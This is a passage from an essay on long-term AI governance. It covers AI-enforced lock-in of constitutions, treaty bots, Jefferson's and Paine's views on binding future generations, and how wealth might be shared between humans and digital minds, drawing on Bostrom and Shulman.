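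AI could preserve rules as well as rulers. Forethought gives the example of a system trained to enforce one constitution. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that digital error correction could keep the record of such goals exact, so an institution run by AI could pursue them for millions of years or more. The institution would also have to be powerful enough to defeat anyone who opposed it, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Holden Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument.

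In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe a version for rivals called treaty bots, which are AI systems that two distrustful parties build together to enforce a deal. If one side is much better at hiding flaws in software, the weaker side could design the system and the stronger one could inspect it. Ordinary people dealing with AI companies would usually be the weaker side, so they would need their own experts.

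Bostrom and Shulman also give a reason to want such stability. If a society of digital minds ran much faster than ours, and wars, revolutions and seizures of property sped up with it, nobody could expect to live through them safely. For example, if that society ran 100 times as fast as ours and its constitutions failed every 17 years by its own clock, a person who lived to 80 would go through about 470 of them, so Jefferson's schedule would not work for her.

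Still, an incorruptible enforcer would end the slow decay that has limited past generations' control over the living. Paine's reply that the living can repeal a law would no longer hold if machines kept them from repealing it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early on, especially ones that might remove the wish to reverse them. If people do use AI enforcement, the case for protecting the floor and the procedure for changing everything else is much stronger than the case for protecting a particular division of wealth.

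### Leaving everything open

Waiting to fix the rules would let later people decide for themselves with better information, but not if a few owners have taken control in the meantime. Children born in 2060 could inherit the legal power to rewrite every rule but have no means of using it. Jefferson made the same complaint about the power of repeal.

His principle also weakens the owners' claims. He held that a person's property reverts to society at death, and that heirs receive it only because the law lets them. He wanted nations to be free to end hereditary offices, feudal privileges and perpetual monopolies, and suggested that copyrights and patents last 19 years. Anyone who rejects a permanent public claim because the dead shouldn't rule the living therefore has to explain why company shares may pass from heir to heir without limit.

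This argument is sound but easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to impose a permanent rule can claim that someone worse would otherwise do it. It is most convincing for rules that leave later people better able to change things than they would be without them. It also depends on how likely power is to concentrate. If today's support for people who don't work rests on habits that would outlast their leverage, as Trammell and Ho think it may, doing nothing binds later people much less.

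### Claimants who aren't human

Some of those who come later may be digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether any current AI system is conscious to some degree. A constitution that permanently reserved all wealth for humans would deny digital minds a share before anyone knew whether AI systems had such experiences or interests.

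Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that including digital minds on equal terms could be ruinous for people. Software can be copied quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. Suppose a government divides $2 trillion a year among 100 million people, who get $20,000 each. If 10 billion digital minds gained an equal claim, each person and digital mind would get about $198. Sharing by need might be worse for humans, because the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year. If digital minds had one vote each, they could also vote to change the payments.

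*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two claims. A mind that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources might have a stronger individual claim, whereas a billion ordinary minds have a strong claim only as a group. This matters for a floor because the number of claimants changes its cost but not what each of them deserves.

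Shulman and Bostrom consider several defences of special treatment for humans. States already support their own citizens more generously than needier foreigners, and perhaps a species may likewise favour its own members. They warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. An argument based on closer social ties wouldn't exclude an AI assistant that somebody talks to every day. They find it easier to justify limits that people would accept for themselves. If a person could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably make parents set aside money for each child's upkeep first. If people could clone themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies.

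These limits seem much fairer than a permanent human monopoly, because they deal with mass copying and leave open what a digital mind is owed. They also guard against the opposite mistake, in which a company fills its servers with programs that have no interests and collects their payments.

Humans and digital minds could both do well if the economy became large enough. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that gain far more from them, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think that in a vastly richer world, most people might find the last option at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything. But 0.01 per cent of today's output is about $1.50 a year for each person. Paying everyone $40,000 a year from that share would take an economy about 27,000 times as large as today's, so people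 would need a floor to protect them until then.

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum claims for humans, and are less confident in the larger ones. The smallest is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Next, each person might own a quadrillionth of all the resources humanity could ever reach. For 8 billion people that is 0.0008 per cent, which leaves almost everything for later generations and other minds. The largest is that the humans alive at the time should control perhaps 10 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman also think past generations might deserve some consideration, for instance more than 1 per cent of humanity's part, since carrying out dead people's wishes may benefit them. Paine would have given the dead nothing, because he held that people's wants end when they die.

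A compromise still has to last once humans are outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that are happy and want to uphold it. Parents pass on their values, but they can't specify a child's wishes in advance. If designers could do so for digital minds, those minds might consent to a rule only because the people who made it had designed them to. Bostrom and Shulman accept that giving an AI particular motives isn't generally wrong, but they don't think engineered consent is enough. Human guarantees would be easier to justify if digital minds with other wishes also had reason to accept them, and those minds would have much less reason to object to a human claim to 0.01 per cent than to a claim to everything.
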